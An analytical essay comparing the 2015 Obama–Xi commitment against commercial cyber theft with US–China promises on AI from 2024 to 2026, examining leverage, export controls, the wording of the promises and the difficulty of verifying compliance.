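# The 2015 Obama–Xi cyber agreement as a precedent for US–China AI agreements

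## What the two governments promised on hacking in 2015 and on AI since 2024

US President Barack Obama and Chinese President Xi Jinping announced a set of commitments on computer hacking in Washington on 25 September 2015, at the end of Xi's state visit. The main one was that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own firms. Obama had threatened sanctions in the weeks before the visit, and US officials later accused China of breaking its promise.

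The 2015 agreement is the obvious comparison for the promises the United States and China have been making to each other about artificial intelligence since 2024. Both the agreement and the AI promises concern what people do on computers inside another country, which outsiders struggle to observe, and both rest on the two leaders' word, with no inspectors or court behind them. The 2015 agreement is also old enough to have a track record. The comparison is an outsider's, though, as neither US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nor Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions 2015 when describing the latest AI promises.

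### The 2015 text

Each government published its own document. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) is a fact sheet covering topics such as Afghanistan, ivory smuggling and tourism, with four paragraphs on cybersecurity near the end. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) has 49 items. Item 48 repeats the American cybersecurity paragraphs almost word for word but names China first.

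On theft, the two governments agree that neither will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The promise covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", so it is much narrower than a promise to stop hacking. It applies only when a government steals or knowingly supports the theft, which excludes a gang working on its own. The theft must also happen by computer, so the promise does not cover a bribed engineer who walks out with a memory stick.

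Item 11(6) of Beijing's list, in the part on trade in technology, is broader. In it, both countries affirm that states should not misappropriate trade secrets, by computer or any other means, to give their companies an advantage. They also affirm that neither states nor companies should use illegal methods for commercial gain. The wording is softer than in item 48, which uses "will" rather than "should".

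Most of the remaining cyber text concerns police work. Each government agrees to respond promptly when the other asks for information or help with malicious activity online. Each also agrees to cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and curb attacks coming from its own territory, and to report the results of those investigations. Both governments keep some discretion, because cooperation has to be consistent with national law and updates are due "as appropriate".

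To sustain these commitments, Obama and Xi set up a ministerial dialogue. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General would chair it for the United States, with the FBI and the intelligence agencies taking part. China would name an official of ministerial rank to lead its side, which would include the Ministry of Public Security (the police), the Ministry of State Security (the main civilian intelligence service), the Ministry of Justice and the internet regulator. The group would have a hotline and would meet first by the end of 2015, then twice a year.

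Under the agreement, the dialogue was meant to review how quickly and how well each government answered the other's requests for help, and the hotline was for escalating problems that came up in answering them. An American official could use a request for help to raise a theft of trade secrets, and the ministers could then discuss why China had or had not responded. But the text did not make anyone responsible for deciding whether a government had broken the ban on theft.

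The Chinese armed forces are also missing from the list of participants, which is odd because the most prominent American case had been against soldiers. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military hackers for economic espionage against six American entities in nuclear power, metals and solar products, according to *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a Congressional Research Service brief by Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015). They add that some observers doubted whether the agreement reflected the intentions of the People's Liberation Army at all.

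In the last of the cyber commitments, both governments welcomed a July 2015 report by a United Nations expert group on norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. They promised to work together to promote such norms internationally and agreed to create a senior experts group to continue the discussion.

### Commercial and traditional espionage

The 2015 agreement depends on a distinction between traditional and commercial espionage that the United States had pressed for years and China had not accepted. Traditional espionage is spying for national security, such as reading another government's cables, mapping its weapons, or finding out who works for its intelligence services. Nearly every capable state does this, including the United States, which did not want to stop. Commercial cyber espionage is hacking by or for a state to steal business secrets for the benefit of its companies.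 The United States considered this theft and held that governments should not do it.

The 2014 indictment concerned commercial espionage. The hack of the US Office of Personnel Management, which came to light in 2015 and exposed the records of more than 21 million people, was traditional espionage. American officials blamed China for it. The loss was serious, but spies have always wanted lists of government employees and their security clearances, and nothing in the September promise would have forbidden the hack.

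Whether a hack breaks the 2015 promise or counts as ordinary spying depends on how the stolen material is used, since the target and technique can be identical. Suppose a Chinese hacker copies a turbine design from an American manufacturer. The Chinese government has broken the promise if the file goes to a Chinese competitor, but it has only engaged in ordinary spying if the file goes to the navy and stays there.

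Rollins and colleagues write that the wording on theft appeared to signal that China accepted the American distinction for the first time. They also note Xi's personal commitment to it. In a speech in Seattle three days before the announcement, Xi said that the Chinese government would not engage in commercial theft "in whatever form", or encourage or support anyone else who tried it. His promise was broader than the agreed text because it had no condition about what the government knows, but he made it in a speech, while the fact sheet contains what the two governments agreed.

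### What kind of promise it was

The two documents are parallel statements in which each government told its own public what the two had agreed. Neither is a treaty. The US Senate never voted on the commitments, no tribunal can hear a complaint about them, and either government could abandon them without giving notice. In mid-October 2015, Conventus Law (2015), a legal news service, noted that the governments had released nothing more detailed than the fact sheet.

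A political pledge like this one holds, if it does, because breaking it would embarrass the person who made it or bring a penalty from outside. *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, by the American law firm Akin Gump, takes roughly this view, saying that the agreement effectively committed Xi himself and considerably raised the stakes for China. It also notes that the agreement did not rule out US action against Chinese companies that had already profited from stolen American information. The United States had therefore promised not to steal for commercial gain, which it said it was not doing anyway, and had otherwise kept its freedom to act.

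A known weakness of parallel statements is that each government can describe the deal as it likes. The US and Chinese accounts hardly differed on hacking in 2015, but they have differed more on AI.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official US–China meeting on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed to hold such talks when they met in California the previous November. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which also included science and industry officials.

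The American delegation raised the safety of AI systems and their misuse, "including by" China. The Chinese delegation objected to US restrictions on China's AI sector, above all export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. It also argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. US officials had said beforehand that they expected no concrete results, and the talks produced none. The two governments issued separate summaries that contained no promises, and they held no second round while Biden was in office.

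Six months later, Biden and Xi made a promise of sorts when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, alongside the yearly summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. According to the White House readout, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly. Beijing's readout included both points, so the nuclear statement, unlike some later understandings, is confirmed by both governments.

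The nuclear sentence does not mention AI and relates to it only because it appears in a passage on AI. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the many places where software might shape that decision without making it, such as early-warning systems or the choice of targets. Neither government defined human control. The two leaders affirmed a need, whereas Obama and Xi had agreed on what their governments "will" and will not do. Xi's agreement was new, but the United States had already adopted the policy for its own forces in 2022, and American officials had spent part of 2024 urging China and Russia to make the same statement.

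### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, met Xi three times in 2026 before the end of November. At their May meeting in Beijing, they agreed to start government talks on AI and set up a bilateral trade council.

The AI talks developed within the trade talks. On 24 September a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had just held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American side in 2026, whereas security officials and diplomats had held the earlier talks in Geneva, and the 2015 agreement had put police and justice ministers in charge.

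Xi then came to Washington on a state visit. Late on Friday 25 September, eleven years to the day after the Obama–Xi announcement, the White House published its list of results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passage from that list and the one China's State Council issued the next day. Both passages have the same main points: the governments establish a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, will meet again in the autumn, and agree to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

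The two governments' accounts differ in small ways, most tellingly in the forum's name. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and writes of "AI incidents" where the White House has "SI incidents". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House announced that both sides had agreed to adopt the new term. If so, Beijing dropped it within a day. Washington also promised the next meeting "by November 2026", while Beijing promised it "in November 2026", a date that Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also gave.

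The incident channel is the most concrete item in either text. Some commentators likened it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but the 2015 hotline is a closer comparison. That hotline had a stated, if modest, purpose and belonged to a forum whose members were named in the text. The AI channel is less defined so far. Berkowitz found it unclear what kinds of incident would justify using it, or what each government would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

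On 10 November, Bessent described part of the agenda in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two governments to compare notes on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports both the speech and Trump's reluctance in September to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead.

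### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting APEC. Three people have described what the two leaders agreed on AI, and their accounts do not match.

Trump's statement was the vaguest. He told NBC that day that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that the two leaders had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

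Bessent was far more specific in a CNBC interview on 20 November, where he counted an agreement on military AI among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in several ways. In one version, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

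These promises differ. An air-defence gun that picks its own targets makes military decisions, but hardly anyone would call what it does a major operation. The gun therefore needs a person in the process on the broad reading, but probably not on the narrow one. "Involved" is also a looser word than "control", the word used in the nuclear statement, since a person can be involved in a decision by pressing a button when a machine recommends it. The Reuters report also mentions "other safeguards" in the understanding but doesn't name any.

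As far as the public record shows, Beijing has not confirmed any of this in its own words. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions. It also presents the line on AI as something Xi said the two sides should do, separate from what they agreed, such as drawing up an action plan for relations.

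China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had already used the phrase before Shenzhen. He told American visitors on 23 October that the two countries should ensure AI development "remains under human control", as Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports. Xi's remark therefore looks like a standing Chinese position on AI in general. It is compatible with what Bessent described, and Xi may well have agreed to more in the room than the readout contains. But no Chinese statement endorsing or rejecting Bessent's version has come to light. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had yet explained how the understanding would work. After Lima, by contrast, anyone could check the American account against the Chinese one.

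It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November, as both governments had promised. On 17 November EconoTimes still described the session as due, and neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions one. It may have taken place quietly, perhaps within the trade talks, like the September session, which became public only when a Commerce Ministry spokesperson mentioned it at a briefing.

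The table compares the three promises about conduct. It leaves out the dialogue and the incident channel, which commit the two governments only to talk.

| | 2015 agreement | Nuclear statement (2024) | Shenzhen understanding (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Form** | Political pledge in parallel documents with near-identical wording | Political affirmation in both governments' readouts | Verbal understanding that Bessent described on television; absent from Beijing's readout |
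| **Scope** | Government hacking to steal business secrets for the benefit of companies; traditional espionage left alone | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Human involvement in "any military decisions" or only in "major" actions, depending on Bessent's phrasing |
| **Means of checking** | No inspections; ministers review responses to requests for help twice a year, with a hotline | None | None made public |
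| **Penalty** | None in the text; Washington kept its own power to impose sanctions | None | None made public |

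## Leverage: why China agreed in 2015 and what might move it on AI

For years, American complaints about commercial cyber espionage produced no results. In June 2013 Obama raised the subject with Xi at the Sunnylands estate in California, and they agreed to work out what Obama called "common approaches" to cybersecurity, but this led to no promise on theft for more than two years. In the meantime, Washington moved from complaining to charging named Chinese officers, and then to preparing sanctions.

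### From the indictment to the hotel

The May 2014 indictment accused five Chinese officers of hacking into U.S. Steel's computers during trade disputes and stealing plans for Westinghouse power plants. Robert Silvers, a former cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Los Angeles Times in 2017 that the US government had never publicly blamed Beijing before. China denied everything and talks on cybersecurity stalled, so on its own the indictment made a deal harder to reach.

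In April 2015 Obama created a penalty that could reach companies. He issued an executive order declaring "significant malicious cyber-enabled activities" a national emergency. The order let the Treasury secretary freeze the assets of people and firms and bar commercial transactions with them, according to an essay from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. A Chinese manufacturer with American customers had far more to lose from these sanctions than a Chinese army officer did from an American indictment.

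Two months later, US officials said Chinese hackers had taken the government's personnel records. This was traditional espionage, and the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said you had to "kind of salute" them. But the breach angered the public, and some Americans wanted Obama to cancel Xi's state visit or reduce it to a working meeting.

A few weeks before Xi's visit, the White House leaked that it was considering sanctions. *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* (Segal) describes them as aimed at people and entities that benefited from cyber theft. But *Obama seeks elusive progress on cyberspying in China talks* (Freking, 2015) reports that they were retaliation for the hack of the Office of Personnel Management. If Freking is right, anger about the theft of government personnel records helped produce a promise about commercial spying.

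Beijing responded quickly by sending Meng Jianzhu, who oversaw China's domestic security agencies, to Washington with a message from Xi that China was willing to stop using state resources to steal American business secrets. On 11 September, the night before Meng was due to fly home, the two sides still had no final text. According to the Los Angeles Times, a group of junior Chinese officials rushed to the White House grounds at nine in the evening but couldn't get past the Secret Service gatehouse. The talks moved to a Marriott hotel near the zoo, where about two dozen officials and interpreters negotiated until three in the morning.

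The Americans wanted Xi to say publicly that China would not help companies steal intellectual property. This demand nearly prevented a deal, because China had always denied stealing any. Beijing gave in, Xi made the statement in Seattle, and the Americans said privately that they would not pursue sanctions.

Obama kept threatening penalties in public after that night. On 16 September he told the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, that he was preparing measures to show China that this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset". Freking reports that by the eve of the summit, officials had decided not to impose penalties before Xi's visit, partly because embarrassing him might have spoiled the talks.

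### What the threat bought

Two former US officials who took part in the talks told the Los Angeles Times that China agreed because it feared the US would sanction firms that had profited from hacking, which would have overshadowed Xi's visit. Both spoke anonymously, and both had an interest in crediting US pressure. But the timing supports their account, since two years of discussion had produced no promise and China sent an envoy soon after the possible sanctions were leaked.

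Segal also thinks the threat "seemed to have worked", but asks whether China had really changed or had only made a tactical move to head off sanctions and protect a summit that mattered to Xi. Either way, the threat got China to sign, and the disagreement is about how much China gave up.

There are good reasons to think China gave up little. Some experts told the Los Angeles Times that Xi already wanted to stop military officers from using state hacking to enrich themselves and their cronies, and to bring China's hackers under tighter central control. The Observer Research Foundation essay adds that Xi's army reforms were meant to prepare the forces to fight wars, and that economic espionage contributes little to that. China also made a similar promise to Britain soon afterwards and accepted the same norm at the G20 in November. It would probably have been slower to do so if it had considered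 the promise a major concession, although repeating it was easier once Xi had made it to Obama. The only clear drawback for China was the loss of face from making the statement publicly.

On the eve of the summit, Patrick Cronin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that China would keep hacking until it began "to pay a cost for it". China signed without being penalized, so Washington's threat of a penalty was enough to get a promise, though not necessarily enough to make China keep it.

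The deal therefore seems to have needed a penalty that Washington could credibly threaten and then withhold, a date by which Xi wanted the matter settled, and a request that China could grant without giving up much. We can't tell from one case whether all of these were necessary. The AI talks have plenty of dates, but the threat is confused, and an ambitious agreement would require China to give up much more.

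### Export controls as a threat

The United States' leverage in the AI talks comes from export controls. It has had these in place since 2022, whereas in 2015 it was negotiating with a penalty it had not yet imposed. The United States can still offer to loosen the controls or threaten to tighten them.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its export controls on advanced chips. Under the new rule, described in ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), exporters need licences to send these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion to China. Data centres anywhere in the world also need licences to supply companies headquartered in China with large amounts of computing power from such chips.

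Obama held back his penalty to get a promise, but the November rule took effect as policy before the leaders met. The Commerce Department's stated purpose was to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computers abroad, which did not include offering China relief in return for a promise on AI. The rule didn't stop Xi from talking to Trump. According to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent by greeting Trump at the airport, and the Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI.

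Washington has also sent mixed signals about whether it will bargain over the controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong controls "should not be up for negotiation", but the Trump administration has treated them as negotiable. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts how the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some advanced chip sales to China in August 2025 in return for 15 percent of the revenue, then approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200 chip in December.

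Both positions weaken the controls as leverage over AI safety. If the controls will stay whatever China does, as Sullivan wanted, China gains nothing by making a promise. If Washington will relax them for money, Beijing can expect to get chips without promising anything about AI. Beijing also may not want the chips on offer very much. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that Beijing doesn't want them at all.

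### Dates

The 2015 deadline put pressure on Xi to agree because he was coming to Washington for his first state visit, which Obama could spoil. Leaders' meetings still push governments to act, and ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* calls them "action-forcing events". But Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by late November and were due to meet again at the G20 in Florida in December. Each meeting puts less pressure on them to reach a deal when the next is only a month away.

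The firmest deadline is 10 January 2027, when the two countries' trade truce expires. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the leaders might negotiate right up to that date (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). AI could be part of a trade deal, but it would compete with tariffs and minerals for attention.

Beijing may worry more about another deadline, the arrival of a new Congress in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told China Money Network that Democrats in that Congress were signalling a push for stricter chip controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said China needed "to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate "night and day" before the G20. This most closely resembles September 2015, when China feared a coming penalty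 and had a summit at which to head it off. But Congress may impose the new controls even if Xi satisfies Trump, which weakens the leverage.

### Pressure first, or pressure as a trade

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, makes the fullest case for pressure in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit in Beijing. McGuire argues that China would not negotiate in good faith because it was only eight months behind and believed it could catch up, and that it would use talks to seek American technology, as it had at Geneva. McGuire therefore wants "maximum pressure" first and a serious agreement later.

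The United States would apply pressure by closing the gaps that let Chinese firms buy American chips, smuggle them, rent them through the cloud or make their own with American tools. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026, and thinks closing the gaps could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. China would then want an agreement, because even modest limits on American AI would make China safer, and it would comply for fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect cheating.

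McGuire sees two alternatives. One is to loosen controls, let China catch up and hope that it behaves. The other is to wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to shock Beijing into cooperating. He argues from nuclear arms control and does not mention 2015. His mechanism differs from Obama's because he would keep export controls off the agenda, so China could not earn relief from them by agreeing. Its reward would be limits on American AI, and it is hard to see why the United States would offer those with a two-year lead.

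The November rule, which closed the cloud gap, turned part of this plan into policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates that with full enforcement the United States would have 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027, compared with 6 times without it. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending on how fast China learns to make its own chips. The leverage McGuire describes could therefore weaken within a few years, and so could an agreement that depends on China's fear of American superiority.

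In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose using pressure on China as a bargaining tool. They start from the September call by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to slow the development of the most advanced AI ("pacing"). They argue that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten throttling and then give it up in exchange for pacing. The obvious thing to throttle is the supply of chips and computing power. Of the two proposals, this one is closer to what happened in 2015, because China could escape the penalty by agreeing. It would also be harder for Washington, which would have to slow down too and give up some of the advantage that McGuire wants to build.

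### Why pressure may work less well on AI

The sanctions of 2015 would have punished theft, and China could avoid them by promising to stop. Export controls are meant to keep China behind in AI, so a promise about safety would not remove the reason for them. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's rise. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts say that Americans who want to slow AI and those who don't both want to contain China. A threat to hold back China's AI unless it accepts a slowdown would confirm that view, even if Washington meant to slow down too.

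China would also have to give up much more to limit AI development than it did in 2015, when it gave up one use of hacking and kept the rest. A limit would restrain its economy, armed forces and intelligence services at once, and McGuire thinks Beijing would treat it as arms control, which Chinese strategists associate with Soviet decline. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls mentioning US–Soviet nuclear coordination to a Chinese counterpart in Beijing, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". The nuclear statement required much smaller concessions, and McGuire doubts that there is any other military use of AI that both governments would willingly forgo.

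MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, reject the bargaining altogether. They want officials and technical experts to share methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons. Neither government would act only because the other did. They criticize McGuire for treating the talks as a negotiation over limits, but agree with him that export controls should stay out of the talks. McGuire wants to keep the controls from being bargained away, while they are concerned that the talks could become another means of holding back Chinese AI.

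They do not discuss 2015 either, and that case is partly evidence against their approach. The talks that began at Sunnylands were not backed by any penalty and did not stop the theft, which China found profitable. The approach suits risks that both governments already want to reduce. It would probably not get China to give up something it values, and they don't expect it to. They leave red lines and limits on releasing models until the two governments trust each other more.

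### What China can threaten

In 2015 China would probably have responded to sanctions with new regulation restricting foreign companies' access to its market, according to the Observer Research Foundation essay. It now has a stronger means of retaliation in its control over rare earths, materials that carmakers and chipmakers need. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several of them, and the shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. That autumn Trump agreed to lower tariffs, and in return China paused its rare-earth controls, resumed buying soybeans and promised to crack down on the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

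Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from fully committing to tighter controls. This makes an American threat over AI less believable than the 2015 threat, since Beijing knows that carrying it out would hurt American factories too. China could also use minerals as leverage to demand chips in return for an AI promise, a trade that McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all want to rule out.

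Beijing has kept open the option of banning mineral exports to the United States. The day after the November chip rule, it threatened countermeasures. A week later, it extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The new suspension lasts only two months, compared with a year for the previous one. It ends on 27 January 2027, seventeen days after the trade truce expires, and the ban will then return unless Beijing acts.

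## Scope and verification: what was banned and how anyone could tell

Washington used the threat of sanctions to get a promise narrow enough for both governments to accept. But the wording made the promise hard to check. Whether a theft broke it depended on the theft's purpose, and a security team that finds a hacker in a company's network usually can't tell why the hacker wants the files or who will use them.

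### Gaps in the wording

Both governments agreed not to "knowingly" support theft, which left room for hackers whom Beijing could disown. Segal warned in *Attribution, Proxies, and U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement* that the agreement might increase China's reliance on such hackers, since army and freelance hacking groups already overlapped. According to Obama, Xi told him he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people on Chinese soil.

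The commercial condition left a bigger gap. According to *Careful what you wish for* (2018), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, China could defend hacking a defence company, or stealing technology with both civilian and military uses, as consistent with the agreement. Washington had its own reasons not to close this gap. The Diplomat's *China-US Cyber Agreements* points out that the United States openly collects intelligence on foreign science and technology to counter it, and argues that some of that intelligence must reach private companies because they do most American research.

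The two countries had not agreed on who would decide whether one of them had broken the agreement, even in a clear case. Knake, in *Avoiding a Game of He Said, Xi Said in Cyberspace*, predicted that if Washington accused China of ignoring requests for help, China would deny it "no matter what the truth is". He wanted Interpol or a new body to track the requests and publish a yearly scorecard. The scorecard would have measured cooperation between police forces rather than theft, which is harder to count.

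Mattis (2015), in *Lingering Questions over the U.S.–China Cyber Affirmation*, notes that the Chinese ministries in the dialogue had no authority to enter army compounds to investigate or arrest anyone. Mattis also argues that to check whether China was keeping its promise, American spies would almost certainly have to get into Chinese companies' networks or communications. To Beijing, this would look much like the commercial spying the agreement banned, and it would have to trust Washington not to pass what the spies found to American companies.

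### A hack of an aircraft maker

A hypothetical American manufacturer sells a jet to airlines and a tanker version with the same wing to the US Air Force. A hacker breaks in, steals passwords, compresses the wing design files and sends them to a server abroad.

The manufacturer's investigators can see which files the hacker took and compare the hacker's tools with those from earlier break-ins. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, lists other clues, such as the language settings in the malicious software, the hours the hackers work and the servers they use. FireEye says it never gets a "smoking gun", but enough of these clues together can point to a particular group in China.

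The investigators can't tell from any of this what the designs are for. If Chinese air force engineers use them to estimate the tanker's range, the hack is traditional espionage. If a state-owned manufacturer uses them to build a military transport, the purpose is still military, but the manufacturer also profits. Gary Brown and Christopher Yung of Marine Corps University raise this complication in *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1*, published in The Diplomat. If the same manufacturer puts the wing on an airliner, China appears to have broken its promise. But the airliner might not fly for ten years, and Beijing could say that the air force had ordered the theft and somebody found a second use for the files later. That would be a defence, because the agreement bans theft only when the intent is commercial.

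One hack could also serve all three uses. Before the agreement, the US government alleged that the Chinese government was both using stolen technology in its military and sharing it with Chinese companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2021).

Real cases were just as hard to classify. In September and October 2015, FireEye watched a group install a backdoor at an American aerospace company, explore its network and collect passwords. FireEye saw no data leave, so there was no known theft to classify. A year earlier, US prosecutors had charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over technology from the C-17 transport and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. FireEye calls this economic espionage, but all three are military aircraft, so it could also count as military espionage.

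Investigators therefore tend to infer the purpose from the victim. On 19 October 2015 the security company CrowdStrike said it had seen seven Chinese attacks on American technology and pharmaceutical companies since the agreement, the first of them a day after the announcement. It reasoned that such intrusions were mainly meant to steal trade secrets, which is a fair inference when the victim is a drug company but a much weaker one when it is an aircraft maker. CrowdStrike had blocked the attacks before the hackers took anything, however, and it didn't explain in detail how it had traced them to China (Dilanian, *Cybersecurity firm*, 2015).

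### What FireEye counted

FireEye's June 2016 study is the main public evidence on whether China complied in the first months. The company reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 compromises, which it defined as successful remote entry into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were at American organizations and 80 in other countries.

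The number of active compromises began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi announced the agreement. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

FireEye's monthly chart of Chinese intrusions doesn't print its figures, so accounts of the drop differ. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* gives 60 in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. Both show a very large drop, which Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) puts at 90 percent in two years.

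On McClatchy's (2018) figures, nearly two-thirds of the decline came before the agreement. McClatchy reports a peak of 72 in 2013, "fewer than 30" in the months before the agreement, and later a low of six. The peak is uncertain, since 72 is also the number of groups FireEye studied and the reporter may have confused the two.

The larger problem is that FireEye counted break-ins, while the agreement banned theft for commercial advantage. Its list of intrusions after September 2015 includes one at a government services company where the hackers seemed to want information on US military projects. This was probably traditional espionage, but FireEye counted it as one compromise, just as it would count theft from a drug company. FireEye gives navigation technology as an example of a "gray area" where nobody can tell what kind of espionage has occurred without seeing how the data is used.

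The count also depended on what FireEye could see, which was mostly its own customers and companies that called it in after a hack. The national security blog emptywheel complained that FireEye didn't show where the decline had occurred, and noted that the latest numbers might rise as companies discovered old break-ins. This delay in discovery could have exaggerated the fall at the end of the chart, though it is less of a problem for 2014 and early 2015. But FireEye sells protection from hackers, so it had little commercial reason to report a decline in hacking.

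US officials were slower to give China credit. In November 2015 the head of American counterintelligence, Bill Evanina, said there was "no indication" from the private sector that anything had changed, according to the Observer Research Foundation. The Diplomat (2016) reported that Clapper told Congress in February 2016 that private experts had found limited Chinese activity but had not verified that a state was behind it or that anyone had used the stolen data for commercial gain. Even after FireEye published its study, a senior official said the government was still assessing whether China was fully complying, according to NDTV.

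CrowdStrike's co-founder, Dmitri Alperovitch, said in October 2015 that he saw "no change in behavior", but he later called the drop in hacking the biggest success "in this arena in 30 years", according to The Hill.

### Why the numbers fell

The agreement can't have started a decline that began more than a year earlier. American pressure might have, since the first indictment of Chinese officers came in May 2014, just before the numbers began to fall. FireEye thinks pressure contributed, along with public exposure of Chinese hacking and Xi's own reforms. It also noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, and Beijing may have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity. The agreement may have helped keep the numbers low afterward, but the chart can't show what would have happened without it.

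Xi's anti-corruption campaign was under way by January 2013, which fits the early start of the fall well. Brown and Yung write in The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 3* (2017) that local army units hacked to supplement their salaries, a practice such a campaign would shut down. Military reorganization fits less well, because Xi put the army's cyber forces into a new Strategic Support Force only on 31 December 2015, after most of the fall, although preparations could have had an effect earlier.

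A less comforting explanation is that Chinese hackers got better at hiding. Suppose hackers break into 100 networks a month, and security companies detect and report 60 of the intrusions. If the hackers then improve their methods so that the companies detect only 20, reported intrusions fall by two-thirds even though the hackers are still breaking into 100 networks a month.

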